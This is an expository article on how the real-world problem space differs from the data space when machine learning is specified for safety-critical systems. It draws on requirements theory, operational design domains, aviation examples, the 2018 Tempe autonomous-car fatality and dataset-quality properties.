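# Problem space and data space in specifying machine learning for safety-critical use

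## What problem space and data space mean

In machine learning, developers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts a program until its outputs fit them. Engineers now build such programs into safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft and hospital equipment, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Developers of these systems must distinguish two collections of situations that are easy to confuse. The *problem space* is all the real situations a system must handle, with the correct or safe behaviour in each, whether or not anyone has written them down. The *data space* is the situations, measured variables and labels in the data that developers use to build and test the system, and how often each occurs in that data.

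In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera films the road, a program searches each picture for pedestrians, and a controller applies the brakes when one is too close. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same minimal arrangement of a detector that learns from data and a controller that follows fixed rules. The problem space includes a commuter on a zebra crossing, a child who runs out between parked vans, a wheelchair user at dusk, a man asleep on the carriageway, and a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus, for which the car should not brake. Suppose the developers have 200,000 frames from test drives in two cities, nine-tenths of them in daylight, and annotators have drawn a box around every person they noticed. Those frames and boxes make up the data space. If no wheelchair user crossed in front of the test cars, the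 data space contains none. It includes the brightness and colour of each pixel but not how slippery the road was, because the camera doesn't measure that.

The data space can contain records that match nothing in the problem space. A simulated frame may show a pedestrian hovering above the tarmac, and an annotator may have labelled a postbox as a pedestrian. Conditions also occur at different frequencies in the two spaces. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that in effect produced the training records, and the *operating distribution* is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. Developers judge a dataset by its *coverage*, which is how much of a stated set of conditions or combinations of conditions it contains, and by its *representativeness*, which is how closely its frequencies match those of the operating distribution. Improving one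 can reduce the other. For example, filming five thousand extra crossings at night improves coverage of darkness, but makes the dataset less representative if few people cross real roads at night.

### From hazards to code

Safety engineers specified software long before any of it learned from data, and they start by considering harm. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. For the braking system, one hazard is that the car holds its speed while a person stands within stopping distance. Another is that it brakes hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the usual sequence: engineers identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, devise mitigations, and write safety requirements that the design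 must meet and the tests must check. Someone must also decide how much risk is tolerable. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a lorry on a motorway when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The lorry may collide at the front, rear or side, or leave the road, and the acceptable risk of death in the example is one in 10⁸ hours.

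The requirements then become more detailed in steps. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) distinguishes high-level requirements, which set out what the design must do, from low-level requirements, which specify how to program it, often in formulae or pseudocode. A high-level requirement for the braking controller might be to command full braking whenever a pedestrian is within stopping distance. The low-level requirement would give the formula for that distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the system delay and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is about 16 metres.

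A programmer can turn the formula into code without guessing. An auditor can start from the line of code and work back to the formula, the high-level requirement and the hazard. This property is called traceability, and DO-178C, a key safety standard for aircraft software, calls for it in low-level requirements. The results become part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

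### What has to be true of the world

Code that follows its requirement exactly can still fail to prevent the harm, because the requirement concerns people and cars on a road, while the program only receives and sends signals. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the difference with a lift. The customer wants the lift car to stop at the floor. The control program cannot directly control the car's position; it interacts with the outside world through a motor switch and a sensor at each floor. Facts about the equipment make the task possible. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car coast for 14 inches, the same program leaves it nearly six inches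 above the floor, even though the program contains no error.

Jackson and Pamela Zave turned this observation into a general account of requirements in the 1990s, and Zave places its mature form in their joint paper of 1997, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Bennaceur and colleagues write its central relation as

D, S ⊨ R

Here R stands for the requirements, the conditions that people want to hold in the world. D stands for the domain assumptions, the conditions that hold there whatever the machine does. S is the specification, which states what the machine must do with the signals it shares with the world. The symbol ⊨ means that R holds in every situation where D and S both hold. In place of D, Jackson uses E, for the environment, and *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) uses K. Both use ⊢ instead of ⊨, which means that one can prove R from the other two. *Understanding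 and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) adopts Jackson's version for systems with AI components.

For the braking system the three parts might be these:

- R: the car does not hit a person in its path.
- S: whenever the camera's picture shows a pedestrian within stopping distance, the machine sends the full-brake command.
- D: any person that close is visible in the picture, nobody steps out nearer than the stopping distance, and the tyres can deliver 8 m/s².

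If D is true and the machine satisfies S, R follows. On ice, the tyres may slow the car at only 2 m/s². The car then needs about 52 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it can hit a pedestrian even though the detector and controller both worked as specified. A false assumption may also have caused an incident with an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. According to van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, it may have been the implicit assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The plane landed in rain, and an aquaplaning aircraft moves along the runway without its wheels turning.

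Bennaceur and colleagues deliberately search for false assumptions. They generate scenes in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and collect the scenes in which the car fails to brake properly. The failures included scenes with children, who look small in the picture, scenes with people crossing from left to right, and scenes with bad weather. After each failure, the developers can change the machine, restate what they want from it, or revise D. Extreme fog requires revising D, because nobody had stated how much visibility the system needs. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that the search is complete. It covers only factors that someone has put into the scene generator, so it can't reveal a problem with wheelchairs until someone adds them.

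### Training data as a specification

So far S has been a sentence in English. An engineer can refine that sentence into formulae for the controller, but nobody can do so for the detector, because the specification would have to determine whether each array of pixel values the camera might deliver shows a pedestrian. The National Academies remark that it is unclear how one would specify even that an image contains a car.

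Developers turn to supervised learning instead. They collect pictures as inputs and pair each with a label, the output they want for it, in this case "pedestrian" and a box. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm computes the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. After many rounds, the model reproduces most of the labels, and the developers apply it to unlabeled pictures.

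How well it will do on those pictures is a statistical question. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, goes through a standard guarantee. Suppose that the algorithm chooses from a finite collection of *C* candidate functions, that it has *m* independent examples from a single distribution, and that the function it picks makes no error on any of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the function's error rate on that distribution is at most

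(ln *C* + ln 1/δ) / *m*

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the ceiling on the error is about 0.18 per cent. Large networks need more elaborate bounds, but those too cover only new inputs from the training distribution. Dietterich points out that the error can be arbitrarily large if the inputs in operation concentrate in a region that the training data cover poorly.

Banks and Ashmore, who work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, draw the consequence for specification. In conventional software a programmer reads a low-level requirement and writes the behaviour down. With machine learning nobody breaks the high-level requirement down that far. The training data, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network, determine what the finished program does. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat the training data as an abstract form of the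 low-level requirements, and they want assessors to examine the data with the same care. Starting from the checks that DO-178C applies to low-level requirements, they arrive at nine things an assessor needs confidence in. The data should

- relate to the intent of the high-level requirement;
- contain no bias;
- be sufficient;
- be correct in form and meaning;
- include faults and abnormal conditions as well as normal ones;
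- be consistent with themselves;
- conform to standards;
- suit the computer on which the program will run;
- allow verification.

They try the list on a fictional drone that must use accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed reading to recognise whether it has landed on an unprepared strip. A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce almost the same readings as flight, because stray reflections disrupt the altimeter and the accelerometers register little. The dataset then contains near-identical inputs with different labels. A reviewer who found such a contradiction in a written requirement would have someone reword it, but here the designers may have to add a sensor, because the variables in the data space do not separate two situations that are distinct in the problem space. Recording more landings with the same instruments would not help.

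Training data are an unusual kind of specification, though, because they give the correct output only for the recorded pictures, whereas the stopping-distance formula gives it for every speed, including untested ones. The National Academies accept that the data specify the correct functioning of a learned component, but add that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the output for an input between two training examples should lie between their labels. Some learning algorithms make this hard to ensure. Writing about aviation, Cofer (2023) also notes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neither a network's weights nor the individual lines of its code represent design choices that an engineer could trace to a particular requirement.

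The data therefore take over only part of the specification. The hazards, the high-level requirement, the domain assumptions and the braking rule all remain in writing, and two teams that train different networks on the same frames can end up with detectors that disagree about a picture outside the set. This is compatible with Banks and Ashmore's short position paper, which is not based on a real system and presents the nine areas as necessary without claiming that they are sufficient. Banks and Ashmore suggest that machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for a safety-related application when someone can specify the exact behaviour, so they do not regard the missing detail as an oversight that better documentation would fix. How to write requirements for the data themselves is still unsettled. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*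 (2023), which draws on interviews, describes major uncertainty over how to do it for critical systems.

### Other names for the distinction

"Problem space" and "data space" are not a standard pair of terms in safety engineering or machine learning, and writers who draw the distinction use the terms of their own fields. Condurache uses "problem space" to mean the logical framework of the problem that the model solves, and compares it with the "development sample" that engineers hold. Requirements engineers pair the problem space with a solution space, as van Lamsweerde does when he recalls the old confusion over whether a diagram described the real world or the software. Cofer asks whether developers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space" when they judge the completeness of a training set, and Dietterich likewise prefers to compare driving situations in a semantic space, with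 coordinates such as vehicle paths. Other safety researchers write of a semantic gap, or contrast the operating domain that people define with the one a model actually has.

In security research on attacks against malware detectors, "problem space" has a different meaning. It refers to real objects, such as a program file that runs, as opposed to the feature vectors (lists of numbers) that a classifier computes from them. Even an attacker who knows which change to the numbers would fool the classifier still has to build a working file that produces the changed numbers. The recorded file and its vector would both belong to the data space as defined above.

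### The chain from problem to use

To get from a problem to a system in use, developers produce a written domain, a dataset, labels and a trained model. The written domain, called the *operational design domain* (ODD), describes the conditions in which the system is designed to work. For the braking system, it might list paved urban roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and rain or light snow. The term comes from driving automation but is also used in aviation. According to Cofer's outline of AS6983, a certification process for learned components in aircraft, developers have to show that their data are complete and representative relative to the ODD. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which the trained model gives acceptable outputs. Developers don't write it down in advance and can only estimate it from tests.

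Something can go missing at each link:

1. From the problem space to the ODD, the people who write the description can omit a condition or a required behaviour because it did not occur to them or because they could not put it into words.
2. From the ODD to the dataset, conditions that the description admits can be absent from the records or turn up at the wrong frequency, and the sensors may not measure the variable that matters.
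3. From the dataset to the labels, annotators can make mistakes, or developers can settle for a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that serves as the training target in place of the quantity that matters, such as "the driver braked" in place of "braking was necessary".
4. From the labels to the model scope, training can produce a function that matches the labels for an accidental reason, for instance because most pedestrians in the frames stand on white stripes, and that fails when the accident no longer holds.
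5. From the model scope to use, the operating distribution can differ from the training distribution on the first day or drift away from it later.

The edge of the ODD and the edge of the training distribution need not coincide. An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike those the training distribution produces, but it may still lie inside the ODD. For example, the ODD described above includes light snow, but the test drives may all have taken place in summer. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* lists this combination, out of distribution but within the ODD, as a separate class of defect. An input can also resemble the training data when the car is outside its ODD. This happens at 80 km/h on a dry afternoon, when each frame looks like thousands in the training set. A *run-time monitor* is a component that checks during operation whether the model's input or output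 is reliable enough to use. A monitor that compares pictures with the training set would raise no alarm at 80 km/h, so the designers would have to give it the speedometer reading.

Losses at the early links are the hardest to notice. If the people who wrote the ODD never thought of wheelchair users, nobody will have set out to film them. Developers commonly hold back part of the same records for testing, so the test set also lacks wheelchair users, and the detector's test score is the same whether or not it can recognise them.

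## From the real-world problem to a written operating domain

To write an ODD, developers choose parameters, which are features of the road, weather, traffic or vehicle that can vary between trips. For each parameter, they state the values that the system must handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a procedure for aircraft systems that contain neural networks. It takes its table format from ISO 34503, a standard for describing the ODDs of automated road vehicles. The rows cover scenery (whatever stays in place), the environment (such as weather and radio links) and moving elements (including the vehicle itself). Each row gives a parameter, a range with its unit, and the word "include" or "exclude". The system must work under every combination of included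 values, and the operator must not use it in any excluded condition.

That rule makes it risky to fill in the rows one at a time. Suppose the table for the braking system includes speeds up to 60 km/h and, in another row, light snow. The developers have then promised that the car can stop for a pedestrian at 60 km/h on snow. With the same 0.3-second delay as before, stopping from 60 km/h takes about 22 metres at a deceleration of 8 m/s² and about 74 metres at 2 m/s². If the camera recognises pedestrians reliably only within 30 metres, the car can keep that promise on dry roads, but on a surface that allows just 2 m/s² it would have to stay below about 37 km/h. The developers therefore need to specify how the parameters are related, in this case with a speed limit that depends on tyre grip. On a graph of speed against grip, this limit removes the high-speed, low-grip corner of the rectangle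 formed by the two separate ranges.

Aircraft designers face the same problem with more parameters. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, note that the parameter ranges define a multidimensional region and that the ODD is often only part of that region. Their parameters also cover system health, such as whether the system must keep working after a sensor fails. The researchers would record how often values occur as well as their range.

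Werner and colleagues try their procedure on PYCASX, a program that warns pilots of a collision and advises them how to turn, climb or descend. The table for the whole system gives altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The neural network that advises on climbing and descending needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its table lists that instead. The range of this difference follows from two other rows. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, so two aircraft can close a gap of at most 10,000 feet in that time.

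A diagram of everything involved in an encounter, and how those things relate, then revealed a parameter missing from the first table, the pilot's reaction time. Werner and colleagues set it to zero, as earlier research had done. If two aircraft approach each other vertically at the full 10,000 feet per minute, a pilot who takes five seconds to react loses more than 800 feet of separation. Zero is unrealistic, but a reviewer can challenge it because it is listed in the table.

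Reviewers cannot challenge a parameter's row if the table doesn't have one. Under the format's rules, developers assume that unlisted parameters do not affect the system, and they must validate that assumption later. The table does not show whether someone considered a missing parameter and dismissed it or nobody thought of it. Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for the network that advises on turns with one that the MLEAP research consortium wrote for the same task. MLEAP lists six parameters, while Werner and colleagues list 18 (they count 16 in their text). One of the extra rows restricts the type of aircraft to aeroplanes, and without it helicopter encounters could enter the training data unnoticed. Two competent teams can thus write very different lists for the same problem, and even the longer list may be incomplete. Werner and colleagues recommend that experts review the list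 to check it. They also suggest searching existing datasets for parameters that the experts missed, but warn against deriving the whole ODD from a dataset, which may not match the conditions of use.

### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers build it from. Much of the intention is never put into words. The gap includes both conditions missing from an ODD and behaviour that was never specified, such as what a car should do when every available manoeuvre will hurt someone.

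Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. One is that the system works in a complex and unpredictable environment, which they call an open context. City streets hold many road users with different shapes, speeds and abilities, and new kinds of vehicle will appear. People will also change how they behave once automated cars are common, so releasing the system can make the list out of date.

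Another cause is the system's complexity. A self-driving car combines several types of sensor, each with its own weaknesses, and learned components can respond very differently to scenes that look the same to a person. In one illustration, a detector gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, it gives the same object a 26 per cent probability of being a pedestrian and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign. Engineers who cannot predict such jumps have trouble identifying the conditions in which the detector will work, and so setting the limits of the ODD.

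The remaining cause is that decisions move from people to the machine. A driver supplies judgement that nobody has to specify, for example when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. At Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, the car drives itself within its ODD with nobody standing by to take over, so the developers have to specify that judgement.

Burton and colleagues conclude that a complete specification of the environment for urban automated driving is impossible. They argue from the nature of the task, without a proof, and accept that engineers of any complex system struggle to capture what users want. Although an ODD needs to include only what matters for safety, it is hard to know what matters when the detector is learned. The colour of a coat is irrelevant to whether a car should brake, but it may determine whether the detector finds the person wearing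 it. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot tell which patterns in the data a deep network will rely on. To decide which parameters are safe to leave out, developers would need to understand a model they have not yet trained.

Burton and colleagues argue that when a model learns from examples what nobody can write as rules, the difficulty moves elsewhere, because the developers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never managed to specify. They also describe restricting the environment in which the system operates. A system may drive only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, or only in a mapped part of a city. These restrictions make the system less useful. A boundary on a map also doesn't control who enters the area, so a car that stays on familiar streets can still meet a pedestrian who does something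 unexpected.

### A take-off envelope

Kaakai and colleagues use one graph to show several ways a written domain can differ from the task. The graph plots altitude against Mach number (an aircraft's speed through the air divided by the local speed of sound). An irregular hexagon marks the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an imaginary aircraft should be able to fly. The designers assign one part of this envelope, the take-off region, to a component that contains a learned model. The component's ODD allows Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The lower altitude limit is negative because some runways lie below sea level.

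Heavy aircraft, such as cargo planes, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The designers may have meant to exclude cargo planes. If not, they missed a requirement, and the upper limit should have been Mach 0.5. The omission will then become apparent when cargo planes use the system. The written range is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the intended use can tell whether the designers excluded cargo planes deliberately or by mistake.

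The designers know that they have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train a model there. They therefore restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, while the component that contains it remains responsible down to −1,300 feet. The component must intercept inputs from below sea level before they reach the model and pass them to some other function. The known shortage of data thus leads to a design requirement, but nobody can write a similar requirement for the cargo planes until someone notices that they are missing.

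To sort what such a system may encounter, Kaakai and colleagues define six categories of data:

- *Nominal* data lie in the interior of the ODD and are correct.
- *Outliers* lie outside the ODD.
- *Edge cases* lie on its boundary, with exactly one parameter at its lowest or highest allowed value.
- *Corner cases* have two or more parameters at such extremes. A feasible corner belongs to the ODD and an infeasible one does not. (The formal definition in the paper has "at least one", which would turn every edge case into a corner case.)
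- *Inliers* appear to lie inside the ODD only because of an error in handling the data, such as a wrong unit.
- *Novelty* data lie inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if the ODD included a parameter that its authors left out.

A point's category depends on whether one applies the model's ODD or the component's. The table below uses a model ODD that starts at 0 feet and the original version of the component's ODD, which starts at −1,300 feet and ends at Mach 0.4.

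| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal |
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0.5 at −1,300 ft (cargo plane) | Outlier | Outlier |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft | Inlier | Inlier |
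| 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air | Novelty | Novelty |

The corner at 15,000 feet is infeasible because no airport has a runway that high. The two ranges alone would include it, so here too the ODD needs a relation between its parameters. The cargo plane at −1,300 feet becomes a feasible corner case once the designers raise the limit to Mach 0.5. The scaling error moves a point from far above the take-off region to well inside it, and the model then responds to the wrong altitude.

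The point in warm air shows what can happen when the ODD omits a parameter, since it has no row for temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number there. At 97 metres per second, it flies at Mach 0.30 in air at −13 °C and about Mach 0.29 at 10 °C. Warm air can also reduce engine thrust, so the right command may differ even at the same altitude and Mach number. If all the training records come from cold days, the model receives an altitude and Mach number similar to many in its training data and gives the cold-day response. In the example of Kaakai and colleagues, an aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet gets the response suited to Mach 0.225. Those figures can only be illustrative, because at constant airspeed such a large drop in Mach number would require the air's absolute temperature to be about 1.8 times as high.

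The real situation has three coordinates, Mach number *M*, altitude *h* and temperature *T*, but the written domain specifies only *M* and *h*. Two situations that differ only in *T* are therefore either both inside the domain or both outside it, and a run-time monitor that checks the same two parameters cannot distinguish them. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the system could detect novelty data during operation, the relevant feature would already be among the parameters, and the data would no longer count as novelty. A monitor may still catch the consequences if the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on identifying parameters thoroughly during development and studying data from service afterwards. Aircraft already measure air temperature, so it would be easy to add to this ODD once someone had identified it as relevant.

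The scheme is a set of concepts for a future aviation standard, and its acceptance depends mainly on agreement within the committee drafting the standard. It gives developers names for the ways an ODD can be wrong, but no procedure for finding a missing parameter.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet (116 metres) away.

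According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber restricted its tests in the area to mapped routes on urban and rural roads other than highways, speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and weather without heavy rain or snow. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists night-time among the permitted lighting conditions. The car was on a mapped route at just under 45 mph, on a dry road with street lighting, so it was within all these limits.

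The assumption about how people cross a road was in the software that predicted where each object would go, not in any of the limits. The software assigned goals to objects by class, so it normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still extrapolate a path for those pedestrians from their observed movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, because it ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and that, for this reason, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

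The recorded data show what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
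| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those caps, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop. The system had therefore detected something in time to stop for it, but had not predicted that it would enter the lane. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. Because braking within the caps could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at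 39 mph.

The design depended on a false domain assumption, part of *D* in Jackson and Zave's notation, which was roughly that people cross at crossings. The error could have been noticed. The brickwork on the central reservation looked like a footpath, even though signs there prohibited crossing, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In a 24-hour count three months later, the city recorded 66 pedestrians along that stretch, although a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. The system reported no sensor or system failure on the night, so the case fits the scope of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that addresses hazards arising without a malfunction.

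The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than this omission. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency in people supervising automation, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In its findings, the NTSB treated the missing pedestrian behaviour as a limitation whose risk Uber had anticipated but did not manage adequately.

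Other decisions removed protection that might have made up for the omission. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the figures are probably optimistic.

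Uber provided evidence about the omission itself. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is also a developer's estimate, and it covers several changes together, because Uber had also stopped the software from discarding an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Even so, the two estimates suggest that either software that accounted better for pedestrians or an independent emergency brake could have prevented the death.

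### Using failures to revise the domain

Bennaceur and colleagues use a simulator to search for false assumptions as part of a framework they call REAL, for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". They treat each failure as a counterexample to *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*. A formal grammar, a set of rules for building valid combinations, defines a scene as an actor, an environment and a behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm generates the scenes and favours those in which the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily.

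The framework then discards failures from scenes that are physically implausible or outside the intended ODD. Engineers group the rest by what they have in common and state each group as an obstacle, a condition *O* that rules out the requirement (*O* ⇒ ¬*R*), such as "The pedestrian appears too small in the picture". For each obstacle, they then change the machine, restate the requirement or revise *D*, for instance by adding a minimum visibility to the ODD.

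Revising *D* differs from the other two because it can make the formula true without changing either the car or the aim. If the system fails in fog, excluding fog from the ODD removes the counterexample, but fog will still occur. The revision improves safety only if something keeps the car from driving in fog, such as a rule for operators or a check at run time. Excluding fog also reduces what the system can do, a drawback that Burton and colleagues attribute to any narrowing of the domain.

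For their evaluation, Bennaceur and colleagues used a standard object detector, YOLOv5, which had learned from a public collection of photographs. They compared several repairs for its failures, chiefly those with children:

- Training on 1,000 additional annotated examples of children reduced collisions in the scenes that had failed from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather. In moderately dense fog, the share of runs with successful braking rose from zero to 100 per cent.
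- Training on 50 hand-labelled failures had almost no effect.
- Braking gently once the detector was 30 per cent confident, and fully above 85 per cent, reduced collisions with children to two in 25 runs without any retraining.
- A larger version of the detector was more accurate but still failed at short distances. The paper blames its slower processing, but the difference is 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres, so another explanation seems more likely.

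They also added visibility limits to the ODD, along with thresholds for confidence and delay. The results come from one simulator and few runs, with only five per pedestrian type in the fog test. No stakeholders took part, although the framework depends on them to judge which failures are acceptable, and there was no comparison with a team working without REAL. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not separate the framework's effect from that of ordinary repairs such as retraining. It does show that the steps can be carried out and that they leave a record linking each repair to an assumption.

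REAL can find an omission that nobody has yet encountered only if the omitted factor is present in the simulator. In one experiment the detector missed an adult at short range, and the engineers suspected background clutter, which they had not set out to vary. Because the simulated streets contained clutter anyway, it could cause a failure that the engineers would notice. But if every simulated pedestrian used a crossing, no number of runs would reproduce the situation in Tempe.

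More subtly, the filter could discard a real failure because a domain assumption is wrong. Suppose a team had written "pedestrians cross only at crossings" into its domain assumptions, and the generator then produced a collision with someone crossing elsewhere. The framework would treat that failure as spurious because it lies outside the intended domain, so it would not be analysed unless someone questioned the assumption. Bennaceur and colleagues leave that judgement to people, and expect them to extend the grammar as they learn more about the domain. They plan studies with practitioners to see how well people do this.

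## From the written domain to a dataset

The braking system's ODD does not specify what to film. The entry "Light snow: include" could be met by ten frames or ten thousand, with flakes in the air or only snow on the verge. Developers therefore write data requirements, which state what the records must contain, how many are needed and how good they must be. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reproduces extracts from guidance by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in which the agency expects applicants to write such requirements for all data used in training, testing and verification.

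For the row on light snow, the requirements might specify 2,000 separate crossings in falling snow, a quarter of them after dark, with children, adults and wheelchair users in each kind of light. They might also specify the camera model, its height above the road, and the minimum size in pixels of a child 30 metres away. A collection plan then sets out the routes, dates, crews and volunteers needed to meet these requirements. The plan could be to send two cars to a northern city for January and February, and to stage the wheelchair crossings on a closed track because the crews would meet too few by chance.

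The collected records will differ from the plan. If the winter is mild, it may snow on only three days, and the 2,000 crossings will then show the same few streets in the same weather. Developers can discover this only if the crews logged the weather, place and time for each frame.

### What practitioners report

For *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2024), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they write such requirements. The paper is the longer version of *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight of the practitioners worked at five companies, including a car manufacturer and a developer of automatic driving, and the other two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers identified 17 challenges from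 the transcripts and sorted them into six groups. Eight of the challenges concern training data.

Four interviewees said that they had no guidelines for selecting data, which the study attributes partly to undocumented habits. Six said they lacked requirements for variety in the data or criteria for deciding when a dataset is complete. One had a requirement that images contain a road but was unsure what sort of road. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Five said that the safety standards used at their companies gave no suitable guidance. One of these five complained that ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers failure rates for hardware but gives none for software.

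Another challenge is that the operational design domain (ODD) depends on the available data. The ODD is supposed to determine what data to collect, but a team with no data from snowy conditions may end up with an ODD that excludes snow.

The study drew on ten people chosen for the variety of their roles, so it can help identify these problems but cannot show how common they are. Heyn and colleagues checked their conclusions with six more specialists, who all agreed that the field needs new ways to specify variety and completeness. However, those six were attending a meeting of a research project on requirements for automotive perception, so they were likely to be sympathetic to that view.

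It also notes that written data requirements can help engineers build run-time monitors. For example, if a requirement sets a minimum image brightness, a monitor can raise an alarm when the camera's pictures are darker than that.

### Four properties of a dataset

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, name four properties that a dataset for a safety-critical system should have. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases, uses the same four headings. Each is easiest to understand from a dataset that lacks it:

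- *Relevant* data match the behaviour that developers want in the intended domain. A collection of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
- *Complete* data include suitable combinations of features across the domain. If each kind of animal always appears against its own background, the set is incomplete, and a model may learn to recognise the background.
- *Balanced* data contain enough examples of each class or feature, whatever the domain looks like. A medical study that relies on volunteers may consist almost entirely of people aged 20 to 40.
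- *Accurate* data record and label the world correctly. Two annotators may disagree over whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the set then contains both answers.

Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. Suppose that 500 of the 200,000 braking frames show a pedestrian. A program that never reports a pedestrian is right on 99.75 per cent of frames, so detecting them would barely reduce the average error that a learning algorithm minimises. The dataset is unbalanced, even if pedestrians are exactly that rare on the road. Completeness depends on how the dataset compares with the road, so judging it requires an account of everything that might have been in the set. This is why Ashmore and colleagues find it so much harder to measure than balance, which only requires counting the examples in each class.

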